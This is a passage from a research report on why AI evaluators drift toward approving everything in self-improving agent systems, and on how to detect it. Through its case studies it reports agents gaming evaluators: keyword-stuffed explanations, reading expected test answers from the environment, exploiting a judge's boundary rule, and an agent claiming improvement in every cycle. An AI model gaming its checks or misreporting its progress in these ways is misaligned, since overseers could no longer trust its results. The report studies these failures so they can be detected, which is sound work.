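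More recent judges show the same tendency on a different kind of work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that complete tasks by clicking through computer applications. A large group of judges accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter and so missed some successes. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for at least 48% of its mistakes. The judges leaned further towards leniency on the harder tasks.

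Approval bias is well established for evaluators that nobody is revising, though it varies a good deal between models. How much it contributes to drift is less certain. A constant bias would raise the pass rate from the start but wouldn't make it keep rising. For the pass rate to rise during a run, something has to weaken the evaluator's checks or steer the agent towards work that gets past them.

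### Self-preference explains only part of the problem

In many self-improving systems, the same model does the work and grades it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "self-enhancement bias", in which evaluators prefer their own responses. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites earlier findings that this favouritism can extend to other models from the same family. Training can build on such preferences. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) warns that using a judge's raw score as the reward makes the agent settle too early on whatever the judge prefers. Its method uses the score only to adjust another reward within fixed limits.

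If self-preference were the main cause, a judge from another model family should catch the errors. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers, and training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had approved. The model did not see the answer key when answering or judging, and the key was used only for auditing. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate.

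Zhou then gave the answers to judges not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge approved.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the agent's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B (same family, larger) | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B (another family) | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (another family) | 48% | 57% |

Gemma approved about as many of the wrong answers as the agent's own model did, so the failure does not require self-preference. The agent had found mistakes that look right to several models. Llama's increase was smaller, so there may also be some effect specific to the Qwen family, but even Llama approved more than half of the wrong answers by the end. Using a different company's model as the evaluator would have reduced the problem in some cases and hardly at all in others.

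The inflation wasn't inevitable either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both agent and judge, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs but not in the other two, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was also much smaller when the Qwen model could reason at length and got most answers right.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which the judge's rewards did not inflate. The judge was calibrated, meaning that the probability it gave of an answer being correct roughly matched how often such answers were correct. It scored 25,600 answers from a small model in training without seeing the answer key. Across those answers, its average reward never exceeded the true accuracy and, if anything, was slightly too low. This is a single training setup, but it shows that an agent does not always find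 a way to win unearned approval from its evaluator.

### Why approval rather than rejection?

An evaluator that rejects everything is just as consistent as one that approves everything. A goal based only on consistency cannot favor either, so something else must determine whether the evaluator drifts toward approval or rejection.

One possible reason is that the evaluator approves by default when it has little evidence. *Benchmark Factory* includes a grader that saw only the agent's own account of a code change. It had little evidence that the code worked, yet it gave scores between 0.90 and 1.00, as did the grader without a reference. But defaults can depend on the prompt. When Zhou had Llama and Mistral models judge the same set of programs, they rejected too many under a strict prompt and approved far too many under a lenient one.

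The agent also pushes toward approval. It learns to repeat what earned approval, so it will find and use any leniency in the evaluator, while nothing rewards it for finding ways to be rejected. An evaluator that becomes too strict lowers the score, which makes a system that selects on scores more likely to discard it and a developer more likely to investigate. In Zhou's training method, each lesson needs one approved and one rejected answer to the same problem, so learning would stop if the evaluator approved everything or rejected everything. But scores would rise as the evaluator drifted toward approving everything and fall if it drifted the other way. This asymmetry is an inference from how the systems work, since no experiment here varied it while keeping the rest fixed.

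Without that pressure from an agent, the evaluator's form and the reviser's habits may matter more. If an output has to pass every item on a checklist, adding items can only make the evaluator stricter, and deleting them can only make it more lenient. In the rubric experiments of Asgari and colleagues, where no agent learned from the grades, one rubric became more lenient and another came to reject nearly everything.

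The Red Queen Gödel Machine also moved towards strictness, at least for a time. Its grader of mathematical proofs began with a bare instruction to assign one of four labels. The search first added a detailed procedure, along with instructions to be conservative and to be especially strict when a proof relied on large unproved steps. A later revision brought the grader's results closer to human grades. Iacob and colleagues describe this revision as giving credit to proofs that took a different route from the reference solution or cited standard results briefly, while still failing those with fatal gaps. Comparison with human-graded proofs could show which of the grader's strict verdicts were mistakes.

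## Can the pass rate approach 100% when the evaluator has not changed?

The pass rate can approach 100% even when the evaluator has not changed, because an agent can learn to produce work that the evaluator always approves. Iacob and colleagues saw this happen in a control run of the Red Queen Gödel Machine. This failure differs from evaluator drift because the outputs change while the grading stays the same. Anchors that keep an evaluator from becoming more lenient may therefore not help.

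A figure of 100% can also refer to either the share of outputs that an evaluator approves or the share of proposed changes to an agent that a system accepts. A system can accept every change while its agent still fails most of its tasks.

### A frozen reviewer that accepted every paper

Iacob and colleagues tested how much evaluator replacement matters in the Red Queen Gödel Machine by disabling replacement in a run where one AI agent wrote machine-learning papers and another reviewed them. The writer worked from the titles and abstracts of real papers. The reviewer accepted or rejected each paper, and the search favored writers whose papers were accepted more often. The run used Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA.

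By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers (100.0 ± 1.7%). On papers with known human decisions, it matched the human decision 78.2 ± 4.4% of the time. People had accepted half of those papers and rejected the other half, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored about 50%. The reviewer could therefore still tell good papers from bad, at least among papers written by people.

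The pass-rate formula helps to show how odd the result is. On an even mix of good and bad papers, accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f, so the reviewer's discrimination was 2 × 0.782 − 1, or about 0.56. Since t cannot exceed 1, f can have been at most 0.44. Suppose that the reviewer made mistakes at the same rates on AI-written papers. If half of them were good, it would have accepted at most 72%. To have even a one-in-twenty chance of accepting all 75, it would have needed a batch in which at least 93% were good. (The search picked out a writer with a strong record, so a lucky streak is somewhat more likely than this calculation assumes.)

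Either the writer had become excellent or its papers had faults that the reviewer missed. No human rated the papers, so we can't be sure which, but the second explanation seems more likely. In the paper's main experiments, which used a different model, writers began as a single call to a language model that could not run experiments. If the same was true here, it would be surprising for all 75 papers to deserve a place at a selective conference. Automated reviewers also disagree widely. In the main experiments, four of them reviewed the same 100 papers by one AI writer, and their acceptance rates ranged from 1% to 64%. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, which had an answer key, unchanged judges approved more of the wrong answers after the agent's training.

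The fixed-reviewer run kept all the anchors. The human-labelled papers were still used to measure the reviewer's accuracy, but a poor result could no longer lead to the reviewer being replaced. The run is therefore evidence about freezing an evaluator while the agent keeps improving against it, not about what an evolving evaluator would do without anchors.

Saturation also distorts the choice between writers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their long-run pass rate, a value that the real rate should exceed with 95% probability. For a candidate with S approvals and no rejections, the estimate is

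score = 0.05^(1/(S + 1))

A writer with 5 accepted papers out of 5 scores 0.61, and one with 75 out of 75 scores 0.96. Among writers with perfect records, the ranking depends only on how many of each writer's papers the reviewer has graded. A better writer with fewer graded papers would rank lower, and grading more papers would raise a writer's score even if its work stayed the same.

### How agents find the gaps in a fixed evaluator

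Other experiments show more directly how an agent's work can shift toward cases that an evaluator misjudges. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which AI coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot. For a time, one evaluator judged the robot to be parked close enough to reach its target if the target lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agents' parking skill came to stop the robot with the target exactly on the surface of the sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the target was within a millimetre of that surface, but the arm could not reach far enough for the grasps that followed.

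Wang doesn't regard this as cheating, since the agents did what the rule rewarded. The rule may have been right about most places where a person would think to park, but it was wrong at the edge, and it rewarded the agents for going there. For the same reason, an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the work an agent ends up producing.

Much the same can happen with language. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that automatically rewrote the prompts of AI agents, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking compliance. In one case, a language-model judge compared each of the agent's explanations with one written by a human reviewer. The judge favored certain keywords, and the system responded by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of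 them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying faulty clauses.

That pass rate was still well short of 100%. Wahi also found runs in which agents had obtained the expected answers from their working environment, and these scored 100% on all six affected test suites. Runs without access to the answers scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. On one suite of 47 contract cases, the same agent passed every case with access and 68.1% of them without it. The agents also had no tools in the runs without access, which may account for part of the difference.

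The problem came to light because one of the 47 cases mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that passed this case must have seen what the test expected.

These tests had reference answers throughout, and the judge was mostly right to approve output that matched them. The agents had submitted the right answers without doing the work that would let them answer new cases. Reference answers can protect against a lenient evaluator only while the agent cannot access them.

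### Accepting every change to the agent

In the examples so far, the agent had to find a weakness in its evaluator. An evaluator can also provide no real check from the start, as when a system accepts an agent's own account of its progress. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to increase signups. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

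The true result was the number of simulated users who would sign up, which a program estimated from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps in the signup process, and the length of the text. The agent could not see the program or its results directly. Each version of the site was tested on the same simulated users, so chance differences between users could not cause a change in signups.

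Park and Choi compared three evaluators, which they ran with the same agent:

- The self-report evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the site and explained why.
- The judge was a stronger language model that read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could hurt signups.
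- The external check accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Signups are averaged over the three runs, and that average began at 33.3.

| Evaluator | Helpful changes accepted | Other changes accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
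| Stronger judge | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so the self-report evaluator accepted all 18 changes it judged, including ten that lowered signups. The evaluator's true and false pass rates were both 100% from the first cycle to the last, so its discrimination was zero from the start and never drifted.

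One of these runs shows why the failure is easy to miss. The agent's first three changes, which included removing steps from the signup process and adding a clear button, raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added persuasive text, an email field and a customer testimonial. These are common ways of improving a website, but here each one lowered signups, which ended at 91. The system recorded all six changes as improvements.

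The judge did better, with a discrimination of about 0.23, but it made mistakes in both directions. It could see everything on the site but not how users would respond. To test whether this missing information explained the mistakes, Park and Choi used a second task, in which success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. On this task, the same judge accepted every useful change and rejected every change that achieved nothing. Half the changes the self-report evaluator accepted achieved nothing, even though it could see the requirements.

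The external check's rule made it impossible to accept a harmful change, so its perfect record is not a finding. Its higher final result is more informative but less certain, because its three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92, and the last is close to the judge's average. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the check had accepted a change, without the signup figures, the average result was 110.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad changes rather than from giving the agent more information.

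None of the evaluators used human labels, so the experiment didn't remove or test anchors. The size of the gaps also depends on how the simulated users responded to the site. Even the external check could be misleading. In one run, the agent removed the email confirmation step, and signups rose by 7. The judge had sensibly rejected this change because it would bring in unverified accounts, a problem the signup count couldn't reflect.

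Park and Choi began the work after seeing a similar failure in a real web service. An AI system there ran for 61 cycles over about six weeks and judged its own work by whether it had produced a new way of looking at the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups and payments were flat or at zero. There was no comparison run, so this doesn't show that the evaluator caused the stagnation, but its verdicts clearly didn't reflect it.

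A test that once rejected bad changes can stop doing so when the agent gets better at it. Wang's robot system first checked whether a proposed change fixed the recorded failure that prompted it, then compared the old and new software on fresh scenes, where the new version had to do better by a set margin. Sometimes the old version already succeeded on every fresh scene, which left no room for improvement, so the required margin fell to zero. The system accepted about two dozen changes this way. They fixed failures the agents had already seen, but the fresh scenes provided no evidence that they would help elsewhere.

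Wang's figures imply that the system accepted roughly 55 changes, so this weakness may have let through two in five of them. The overall acceptance rate was far below 100% because other parts of the test were too strict. For instance, if a recorded failure had only two examples, a change that fixed one of them could not meet the required 60% success rate.

The robot's main task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, and it never succeeded in 123 rounds. The weak test was only one of several causes. For example, the robot's vision software could find shelves but often couldn't tell which was the top one. The evaluators judged success from the simulator's state and used no human labels. This was a single run without controls, and people repaired the tests and other supporting software 113 times during it, so the evaluators as a whole did not stay fixed. But the loophole required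 no change to the test, only an old version that was already perfect on the scenes in use.

### When every accepted change makes the agent worse

Even if a system accepts only changes that raise its measured score, it can end up with a worse agent. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with a simple construction in which an agent has an even number of tasks. Its true score is the number it would eventually complete correctly, and its measured score is the number it completes correctly within a time limit. The system accepts an update exactly when the measured score rises.

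For example, an agent might be able to do six tasks but always run over the limit. Each update then makes it fast at one task and unable to do another.

| Accepted updates | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Never correct | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The system accepts all three updates because each one raises the measured score by 1. Each also lowers the true score by 1, so the agent ends up able to do only half of what it could at the start. In general, with 2k tasks, k updates raise the measured score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the test or try to exploit it.

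In this example, the share of updates that the system accepts reaches 100%, while the measured score ends at only 50%. A team that counted accepted updates would see only successes. Moser and colleagues call the result "proxy drift", but it is not evaluator drift, because the test stays the same throughout.

The test also never passes a task that the agent got wrong. Its only mistakes are false fails, on correct answers that arrive too late. Quinn and colleagues' point that a false fail merely wastes a retry does not hold here. The test already counts slow successes as failures, so the system loses them without any drop in its measured score. Once they are gone, the measured and true scores are equal, and the measured score can rise further only if the agent improves.

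The proof shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how often a real system would follow one. The construction is designed so that each gain comes with a loss, but an agent may become faster without losing any abilities. Something similar could happen to a coding agent if its tests had a strict time limit and its updates replaced thorough methods with quick ones that work on fewer problems.

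A longer time limit would reveal the loss. If the test in the example had allowed the slow answers to finish, it would have given scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the system would have rejected the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing the agent with a much longer one. They do not establish how quickly the true score could fall if the agent learned when to expect the longer tests.

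## How can a permissive evaluator be told apart from a better agent?

Two checks can distinguish a permissive evaluator from a better agent in most cases. Re-scoring a fixed set of anchor outputs shows whether the evaluator has changed, and having people label a sample of the agent's current outputs shows whether the approved work is good. The pass rate can't replace either check, because better work, a more lenient evaluator, or a blind spot in an evaluator that hasn't changed can all produce the same rate.

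| What happened | Anchors re-scored now | Human labels on current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | Same verdicts as before | Most approved work is good |
| The evaluator became lenient | More bad anchors pass | Much approved work is bad |
| The agent found a blind spot | Same verdicts as before | Much approved work is bad |

Anchors give the same result whether an agent has improved or found a blind spot in the evaluator. For example, Iacob and colleagues' frozen reviewer still did well on old papers while it accepted every new one.

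Developers can also run a saved copy of the old evaluator on the agent's new outputs. If the old copy approves nearly all of them too, the pass rate rose because the outputs changed. If it rejects many, the evaluator's revision explains at least part of the rise, though people still have to decide which version is right. This comparison requires good records, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the grader and rubric versions, the pass threshold and the supporting evidence with every verdict.

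### Detecting a changed judge with a fixed set of anchors

Li worked out the anchor check in detail for a company that monitors an AI product. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores a sample. If the stronger judge's scores fall, either the product has gotten worse or that judge has become stricter.

In Li's main experiments, the fixed set held 200 human-labelled items, and the current judge re-scored one of them, drawn at random, after every fifth product output. If y is the judge's score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1, the gap between them is

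g = (y − h + 1)/2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, and a higher gap means the judge is more generous. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start, because Li averages the gap over all the anchors before monitoring begins and uses this average, g₀, as the baseline. After that, only a change in the judge can move the average gap.

Gaps still vary from item to item, so the company needs to know when a run of high gaps is more than chance. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is unsuitable because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated such a test after each new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

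Li's alternative works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each anchor is scored, that its gap will be above the baseline. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler can use only past results to choose λ, and a cap on λ keeps the money from going below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap averages g₀, the multiplier averages 1, and the game is fair. In a fair game without debt, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the gambler plays. This result, known as Ville's inequality, lets the company check after every anchor without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

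For instance, with a baseline of 0.50 and a bet of 1, a gap of 0.60 multiplies the money by 1.10, and a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.95. If the judge became so lenient that every gap was 0.60, the gambler would pass $100 after 49 anchors.

Another gambler bets that the gap will fall, which would mean a stricter judge. Li runs one pair of gamblers for each quality the judge scores, such as helpfulness or correctness. Five qualities require ten gamblers, so an alarm at $100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to 10%.

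A separate betting test watches the product. It looks for evidence that the stronger judge's average score has fallen by more than 0.05 on any quality within any topic. Li combines the two tests into one of three verdicts:

- "None" means that neither test has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor test has raised an alarm, either before the product test or within a set number of outputs after it.
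- "System" means that the product test has raised an alarm and the anchor test has not done so within that number of outputs.

If the product and the judge both change, the intended verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy.

The product test detects only falling scores, so the verdict can be "none" both when the product has improved and when the agent has learned to exploit a blind spot in the evaluator. That verdict therefore does not show that the agent has improved. The anchor test is the useful part of the method for a team trying to explain a rising pass rate.

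### Why the anchor test has to be fast

When a judge becomes stricter, the product's scores fall along with the anchors' scores. Both tests can detect this change, and the product test may raise its alarm first. The verdict is wrong if the anchor test doesn't raise its own alarm within the allowed number of outputs, which Li calls the guard window. Scoring anchors more often, using a larger anchor set, or widening the window makes this error less likely. Sampling more of the product's outputs makes it more likely, because the product test then detects the change in the judge sooner.

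Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, using existing human ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. The judge changed after the first 300 outputs. The table shows how many runs out of 120 wrongly blamed the product. (In half of these runs the product got worse too.)

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores lowered artificially | 200, one every 5 outputs | 50 | 0 | 6 |
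| Scores lowered artificially | 50, one every 20 outputs | 50 | 98 | 112 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 outputs | 50 | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 outputs | 300 | 10 | 0 |

With too few anchors, the method noticed the change but usually gave the wrong explanation.

Li also replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient and raised average scores by up to 0.07 on most qualities. With 50 anchors, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With 200 anchors scored more often, it detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 outputs or more. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because rising scores cannot trigger the product test.

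When the method misses a change, it reports "none". Li considers this a safe failure, which makes sense for a company that might otherwise withdraw a working product. In a self-improving system, a missed change would be more dangerous than a false alarm, because the search would continue with a lenient evaluator. Even a successful detection might come after the system had accepted many poor variants. Li kept the anchors throughout the experiments and used stored outputs, so no agent was learning from the judge's scores.

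### Why the average score on anchors is not enough

An evaluator can lose nearly all its discrimination while its average score stays the same. Suppose half the anchors are good, and the evaluator at first approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If these rates change to 60% and 55%, the evaluator still passes 57.5% of the anchors, but its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, falls from 0.75 to 0.05.

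Wahi saw a related failure in a system that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of software closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the reference scores on average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system promoted the broken judge. The mistake was found only when a person checked. The system still had reference scores, but it used them to measure average error rather than whether the judge could tell good software from bad.

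*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The 48 anchor proposals included clean ones and ones with flaws that human reviewers had identified. The separation in the table is the difference in average score between the clean and flawed proposals, in standard deviations.

| Judge | Change in average score on anchors | Separation, old version | Separation, new version |
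|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 standard deviations more lenient | 1.88 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 standard deviations stricter | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 standard deviations more lenient | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Qwen and Mistral both became more lenient, but Qwen got better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones, while Mistral got worse. On a larger set of 300 proposals, the new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of them. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

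Zhang and Yang therefore propose checking first for a collapse in discrimination, then for changes in the order of the scores, and only then for a shift in the average score. Their warning signs of a collapse are that more than half the scores are identical or the separation is below 0.30. They chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact values need further testing.

Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. Gemma's shift toward strictness was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on 220 other proposals, where it may have been zero. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was larger beyond the anchors, rising from 0.45 on the anchors to 0.73 on a larger set. Mistral's collapse did not appear when Zhang and Yang tested the same two versions on code reviews. Each test replaced one model with another only once, and no agent was learning from the scores, but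 the results suggest that anchors should come from the kind of work the evaluator grades.

### Checking the agent's current work

People have to check the agent's current outputs to find mistakes it has only recently started making. Even a small sample can expose a gross failure. In the invented blind-spot example from the first section, half the agent's work is bad and the evaluator approves 97% of it. About half the approved outputs are therefore bad, so a random sample of 20 approved outputs would contain about ten bad ones.

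People should label the sample without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. *Benchmark Factory* reports that three engineers reviewed 58 of an evaluator's verdicts on code changes and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were rejections of work that left out details the task never mentioned, so this evaluator seemed too strict rather than too lenient. But the engineers could see its reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

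A different model can serve as a cheaper second opinion, as in Zhang and colleagues' Double Ratchet experiments, though Zhou's results show that models from different families can miss the same errors. An outside judge is also less useful once it becomes part of the system. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes this problem in search engines, where developers use the same kind of judge to rank results, select training data and compare the finished systems, so a system can score well by imitating the judge.

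### Test cases with known answers

Developers can also test an evaluator on outputs made to pass or fail for a known reason. *UI-Mate* (2026), by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes such tests for programs that inspect a computer to check whether an agent has completed a task in its applications. Each program has to reject the computer's starting state and accept a reference solution. A program can meet both conditions and still be wrong if it and the reference solution rest on the same misreading of the task.

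The Tencent team therefore adds two probes and a repair step, none of which requires human labels. The hard-negative probe is a successful result altered to contain a plausible mistake, and the evaluator should reject it. The alternative-positive probe reaches the goal in another valid way, and the evaluator should accept it. If the task were to total a column in a spreadsheet, the hard negative might leave out the last row, and the alternative positive might use a different formula. An evaluator that approves everything would fail the hard-negative probe, and one that rejects everything would fail the alternative-positive probe. When either probe fails, the system repairs the evaluator or the task and runs both probes again.

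Some probes are much easier than others. On 142 coding tasks, the grader in *Benchmark Factory* passed every original code change and rejected every empty change, every change taken from another task, and all meaningless padding. But it passed between 8% and 28% of changes that included only half the necessary files. The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave a blank answer sheet zero marks in all 432 gradings and a reference sheet 99% of full marks on average. Results on easy probes like these can rule out an evaluator that approves everything, but they don't show whether it can catch a convincing mistake, which an agent under pressure to win approval is likely to produce.

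Probes also reflect the assumptions of whoever writes them, as Asgari and colleagues found when a model tested its own rubric.

A limit on the pass rate is simpler but cruder. *Benchmark Factory* requires every agent's pass rate to be between 10% and 85%. When its developers deliberately lowered the grader's pass mark from 60 to 10 out of 100, the grader approved 98% to 100% of the work, which exceeded the limit. But the limit would also reject a sound evaluator whose agent had become very good, and it can miss a bad evaluator. A grader that was given only the agent's own account of its work could still meet the limit if its pass mark was raised to 94.

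### Planted cases that no honest agent should pass

A perfect score can be a warning if the test includes a case that no honest agent can pass. The mistaken full-stop case in Wahi's contract tests worked this way by accident, and Wahi now recommends planting one impossible case, called a canary, in each test suite. With one canary among 47 cases, an honest agent can score at most 97.9%, so a score of 100% triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result.

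A canary can expose leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked. But an evaluator that approves everything would also pass the agent on the canary, so developers have to look at what the agent submitted. If the submission matches the canary's impossible expected answer, the agent probably had access to that answer. If the agent gave a normal answer and still passed, the evaluator is at fault. A canary would probably not have caught Wahi's keyword-stuffing agent, which didn't need to see the expected answers.

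Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built whole benchmarks on this idea in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered software tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so any pass meant that the agent had disobeyed the instructions. An altered test might still be passable by accident, so for tasks from real software projects, they discarded any test that the original correct solution or an empty change could pass.

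### Correcting the pass rate

The first section gave a formula for estimating the share of good work from the pass rate. Lee and colleagues take it from the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

q = (P − f)/(t − f)

Developers measure the pass rate, P, on the agent's work, and the true and false pass rates, t and f, on human-labelled examples. For the evaluator described earlier, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, the formula recovers the true share of 95% from a pass rate of 87%.

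The formula fails for a vacuous evaluator. If t is 1.0 and the pass rate is 98.5%, a tiny change in f changes the answer completely.

| Estimated false pass rate f | Discrimination t − f | Estimated share of good work q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.625 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.50 (impossible) |

With 100 bad examples, a single extra approval moves f by 0.01, enough to halve the estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty:

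variance of q = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − q)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + q²·t(1 − t)/m₁]/(t − f)²

The evaluator has graded n of the agent's outputs, and people have labelled m₀ bad examples and m₁ good ones. The variance is divided by the square of the discrimination, t − f, so it grows rapidly as t and f approach each other. With f = 0.97, 100 bad examples and a very large number of graded outputs, the standard error of q is about 0.28. A 95% confidence interval then runs from 0 to 1, so the correction gives no useful information.

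The correction can fail even when the evaluator performs well on its anchors. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of good work changes, as long as t and f stay the same. An agent that finds a blind spot breaks this condition. In the first section's example, anchors from the agent's old work would give t = 0.95 and f = 0.20. With a pass rate of 96%, the formula gives q = 1.01, which developers would round down to 100%, even though only half the work is good.

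Fiedler's biology test shows a similar error in real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same t and f for both models put it 33 points behind. Measuring t and f separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the estimate was too uncertain to show which model was better. Correcting a self-improving agent's pass rate with error rates measured on its earlier work carries the same risk as using the same t and f for two different models.

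Fiedler recommends another method, PPI++, which starts from human labels on the current model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. As the judge gets worse at telling good work from bad, its verdicts count for less. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true difference. For the evaluator with t = 1.0 and f = 0.97, if half the work is good, even an unlimited number of verdicts would reduce the variance of the human estimate by only about 1.5%.

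## How can an evaluator change without losing its tie to human labels?

An evaluator can change and still follow human judgment if every new version has to beat the old one on the same labelled examples, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. This rule makes it hard for an evaluator that approves everything to replace the old one, but an evaluator can do well on the examples and still misjudge the agent's current work. Other systems are tied less closely to labels. They reward the evaluator for matching a fixed ranking, use labels only to choose between finished versions, or rely on audits by a language model.

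### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

Iacob and colleagues built the system around an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code and prompts of task agents and evaluators, along with a meta-agent that can edit all of them. At each step, the search either adds an edited copy of a workspace or tests an existing one on a single task and records a success or failure. An evaluator succeeds if it gives an anchor its correct label. A paper writer's papers have no labels, so it succeeds if the current evaluator accepts the paper.

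The system divides the run into epochs and changes evaluators only between them:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which grades the task agents' work throughout the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces other evaluators and tests them on the anchors. The frozen evaluator has no influence on these results.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the frozen evaluator with the challengers, using a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy. A challenger needs at least five graded anchors to take part.
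4. The evaluator with the highest estimate grades the next epoch. If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays.
5. When a challenger takes over, the system erases every success and failure that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the papers or proofs themselves, and the new evaluator grades them only if the search returns to their workspace.

If the old grades were not erased, a writer with good grades from a lenient reviewer could outrank a better writer that had faced a stricter one. In a control run that kept the old grades, the ranking of workspaces barely changed after an evaluator was replaced, and the system eventually stopped replacing evaluators.

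Regrading old work costs money, so the system places its checkpoints at powers of two. Even if every checkpoint required regrading everything so far, a run of 12,288 evaluations would need at most 16,383 regradings. Checkpoints every 100 evaluations could require about 750,000. But late epochs are very long. The last checkpoint in such a run comes at evaluation 8,192, so a single evaluator grades the final third, and the task agents have plenty of time to find its blind spots.

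### Why a lucky challenger rarely wins

A challenger that has graded only a few anchors may have a perfect record by luck. The system therefore ranks evaluators by the same cautious estimate that it uses for writers:

estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the record so far and no prior preference for any value.

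In one run, the reviewer labelled 52 of 57 anchors correctly, an accuracy of 91.2%. Its distribution is Beta(53, 6), with a mean of 53/59, or 0.898. The 5th percentile is the accuracy x at which an evaluator would have a 5% chance of getting at least 53 out of 58 right, which works out at x ≈ 0.827. (The extra trial and success come from the ones added in the formula.)

| Record on the anchors | Raw accuracy | Cautious estimate |
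|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 52 of 57 | 91% | 0.83 |
| 28 of 57 | 49% | 0.39 |

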